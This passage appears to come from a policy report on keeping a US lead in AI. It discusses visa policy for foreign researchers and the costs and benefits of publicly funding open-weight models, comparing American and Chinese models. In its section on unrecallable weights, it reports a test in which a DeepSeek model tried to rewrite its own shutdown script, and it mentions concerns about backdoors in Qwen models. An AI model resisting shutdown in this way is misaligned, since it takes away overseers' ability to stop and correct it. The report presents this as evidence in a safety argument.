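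| Policy | Work at home | Leave for the rival after training | Refused or put off, and work for the rival | Net effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open admission | 80 | 20 | 0 | +40 |
| Accurate screening | 79 | 14 | 5 | +46 |
| Screening no better than chance | 75 | 18 | 5 | +34 |
| Accurate screening that also puts off ten good applicants | 74 | 12 | 10 | +40 |
| Open admission with easier residence | 88 | 12 | 0 | +64 |
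| Citizens only | 30 | 0 | 50 | −20 |

Screening helps only if it is accurate and doesn't deter other applicants. In this example, deterring ten applicants, eight of whom would have stayed, cancels the gain. Narrow rules with quick decisions are therefore safer than broad suspicion. Training only citizens does worst because the home country gains 30 citizens but loses the 80 foreigners who would have stayed, and half of the applicants it refuses work for the rival. Training more citizens in addition to foreigners avoids these losses, and Sheehan and Zhuang recommend it. However, investment in high schools takes many years to produce researchers.

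Making permanent residence easier to get is the best option because more foreign students and engineers would stay and fewer would leave. American law limits the citizens of any one country to about 7% of the employment-based green cards available each year, so Chinese and Indian applicants can wait for years. Congress could exempt people with doctorates in AI or chip engineering from this limit. That would cost little beyond the staff needed to process applications and check backgrounds.

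The proposed OPT fee would do the opposite, since universities would still train foreign students but fewer of them could stay and work. If it cut the stay rate from 80% to 60% and everyone else left for the rival, the net effect in the example would be 60 − 80 = −20, the same as refusing every foreign student. Training students and then losing them is closer to what happened to Qian than open admission or exclusion is.

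Using foreign talent to lengthen the lead also has a drawback, because skilled people speed up AI progress. Suppose each unit in the table is worth 0.01 months. Compared with training only citizens, open admission adds 0.6 months to the lead, but 0.5 months of that comes from faster progress at home, which brings dangerous capabilities closer, and only 0.1 from slower progress by the rival. Easier residence adds another 0.24 months, two thirds of it from slowing the rival. So for a government that wants time to prepare as well as a lead, keeping the graduates it has already trained is a better investment than training more.

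## Public funding of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the clearest case of possible leakage among the investments considered here. Anyone in the world can download one on the day its developer publishes it, so Chinese laboratories get the same files as American ones, at the same time and usually for free. A graduate who goes home, by comparison, takes one person's skills to a rival. How much a rival gains from an open model depends on whether it already has a better one.

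How much a release helps rivals also depends on what the developer publishes besides the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. A rival that has only the weights gets a finished model, but one that also has the data and code can learn how to build the next one.

### The programmes and their money

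The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made open models a federal priority. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the administration wanted American open models to set the global standard for business and research, according to NSF. The plan lets each developer decide whether to publish its weights.

The main programme so far is a five-year project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. NSF is contributing $75 million, or about $15 million a year, and Nvidia another $77 million. Ai2 uses the money to build fully open models for American scientists. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the project's computing cluster began work in May 2026 and lists the first results:

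- Molmo 2 answers questions about images and video. A version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key tests. Ai2 published nine new datasets with it.
- Olmo Hybrid is a language model with a new architecture. It matched earlier models with about half the training data in some cases.

In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models that use only some of their parameters for each word. On 30 November it released Olmicro, a set of five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with copies saved throughout their training. The Olmicro models are research tools and are much too small to compete with the best models.

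Ai2 has also lost at least ten staff to Microsoft, including the core of its Olmo language model team, according to GeekWire. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". People familiar with Ai2's finances told GeekWire that its main private funder would probably favour practical applications over new open models in future.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo, launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025 to seek support for a much larger effort. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* asks companies, charities and government agencies to equip at least one American laboratory, and preferably several, with 10,000 or more leading chips. It argues that spreading the same money over many small projects would not produce a leading model. According to Slashdot, Lambert estimates that access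 to 10,000 chips would cost at least $100 million, which is more than NSF is giving Ai2 over five years.

No public programme of that size has followed, but private companies have supplied part of what ATOM called for. Reflection AI released an open-weight model called Beam in October 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small in November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

### American and Chinese open models compared

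According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models lists four for the year, all Chinese.

Ergo has narrowed the gap. Amazon (2026) compared it with other models on nine public tests and three of Amazon's own private tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score on eight of the public tests, while Ergo came first on the ninth and on all three private tests. The table shows five of the twelve results, with Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 for comparison.

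| Test | Ergo (American, open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | Fable 5.2 (American, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself. It kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data, but it drew them from its own businesses, and it designed Ergo for that kind of work. An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gives a similar ranking. On that index, Lambert (2026) in *Podcast #21* puts Ergo at about 38, Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, perhaps in the low 30s. The best American open model is therefore close behind the best Chinese one, and both are well behind the best closed models on most difficult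 tasks.

### What the weights give a rival

The case against public funding is that American taxpayers would pay for a model that Chinese developers could use and improve. Its force depends on two numbers. Let L be the American lead in months, and m the number of months by which the funded model trails the best American closed model. The most that a Chinese developer can gain from the weights is

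L − m months, or nothing if m is greater than L.

If the United States leads China by eight months, an open model that is 12 months behind the best American model gives Chinese laboratories nothing they lack. An open model that is only six months behind could move them forward by up to two months, reducing the lead to as little as six months. The release would not directly improve the best American model, because American companies already have better closed models.

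This loss is currently small because Chinese laboratories can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the models from the NSF project are much weaker. Openness probably helps the United States more than China at the moment. The ATOM Project said in 2025 that researchers were using Alibaba's Qwen models for most of the work on a popular form of reinforcement learning because no American open model was as good.

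But an overall comparison can hide gains in particular skills. If Ergo is better than Kimi at the kind of software work Amazon does, a Chinese developer can train on Ergo's outputs without the thousands of accounts needed to distill a closed model.

The reassurance also holds only while American open models stay behind. ATOM's goal is open models among the best in the world, and if a public programme achieved that, its weights would help Chinese developers too. Supporters can argue that the benefits would outweigh this help to a rival, but not that the rival would gain nothing.

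### What the methods and data give a rival

Publishing how to train a model may shrink the lead more than publishing the model itself. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases, and the final model 18%. It counts sharing this work as a benefit because other laboratories can avoid repeating expensive experiments, but that also helps Chinese laboratories.

Suppose the published results let a Chinese developer skip a tenth of its exploratory work, or 8.2% of its total computing. With effective compute growing 25-fold a year, the earlier formula for a lead built on compute gives a gain of

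12 × ln(1 / 0.918) / ln 25 ≈ 0.32 months,

or about ten days. If American companies save as much, the lead stays the same and both countries reach dangerous capabilities ten days sooner. If American companies had already done those experiments in private, only the Chinese developer gains, and the lead shrinks by ten days.

A single good idea could matter more, because a method that doubled training efficiency would be worth about 2.6 months to a developer that did not already have it. Olmo Hybrid saved about half the training data, which suggests what such a method might look like, though nobody has shown that the saving holds for the largest models. Chinese developers probably learned little from it, because Alibaba and Moonshot had published similar hybrid designs in 2025.

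Publicly funded researchers would harm the national lead most if they rediscovered and published something American companies were keeping secret. Neither the researchers nor NSF could easily know this had happened, because the companies would not want to confirm it.

Companies such as Amazon now release the weights of strong models at their own expense, so public money adds most by paying for the data and methods that companies keep private. But that data and those methods are also most likely to help a rival build better models. Funding small models reduces this risk, though not entirely, because some methods that work on small models also work on large ones.

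### What the United States gets in return

Fully open models are useful to outside researchers who study how AI systems go wrong. According to Ai2, independent researchers have used its models and data to discover unintended behaviour, find gaps in medical knowledge and trace where a model's reasoning abilities came from. Chinese open-weight models are no substitute if their developers withhold the training data, because researchers need that data to find out why a model gives a false answer.

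Much safety research doesn't require a leading model. Olmicro lets researchers compare the same system at five sizes and many stages of training, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model is of almost no use to a rival. Funders can start with small models at low cost, though researchers can't use them to study dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

Reducing dependence on Chinese models is a more complicated benefit. According to the ATOM Project, adaptations of the Chinese model Qwen made up more than 40% of the new language models on Hugging Face each month as of August 2025. The project reported worries about hidden backdoors, insecure code and censored answers. American businesses share some of the concern, and Lambert says Amazon's customers worry about long-term dependence on China.

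China might also stop supplying the models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls would cover transfers of the underlying technology but not access through websites and apps. Days later, a social media account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

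A ban would affect only future models, since nobody can take back weights that an American company has already downloaded. The company would have time to find a replacement before its Chinese model became outdated. Ergo and its American competitors make a replacement easier to find, which weakens the case for publicly funding another general-purpose model.

The third claimed benefit is influence over standards. If developers everywhere build their tools around American models, American companies may find it easier to sell them chips and services. But developers seem willing to switch when a better model appears, so popularity today does not guarantee influence in two years. By the ATOM Project's own figures, Meta's Llama models fell from nearly half of new adaptations in the autumn of 2024 to 15% by August 2025. Even lasting influence would not by itself lengthen the American lead.

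### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can block dangerous requests, suspend customers and fix mistakes. It loses most of this control when it publishes the weights, because its filters stay on its servers and users can retrain the model to remove any caution it has learned. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. The test examined the model's own behaviour, not criminal use, but it illustrates how much protection can be lost when someone runs the weights without those safeguards.

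The added danger of one more open model depends on what criminals can already download, just as the loss of lead depends on what Chinese developers already have. The balance therefore changes at two points:

- The national lead suffers when an American open model becomes better than the best Chinese model at something important.
- Misuse becomes easier when an open model becomes better than every existing open model at something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon.

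For now, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reasonable marker for both the capability level above which an American open model could make misuse easier and the level above which it could help China's leading developers. The two levels would differ if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, because an American open model could then make misuse easier without giving those developers anything new.

Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek compares each new model with the best open-weight and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. When it plans to publish a model, it tests that model without the safeguards that protect its online service.

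| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

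By this standard, Ai2's small models would almost certainly be L1, while the leading model that ATOM wants would be L2 or L3. One weakness of the scale is that the bar for L1 rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger model. If a competitor released a dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one under its standard procedure. The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary.

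The US government has not set a comparable limit on capability. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks, and the Action Plan a year later supported openness more strongly. NSF could still write a limit into its own grants. It could require that CAISI test a model without its safeguards before release, and delay the release if the model was ahead of the best Chinese model or the best open one in a sensitive area. American scientists could use the model through Ai2's servers in the meantime.
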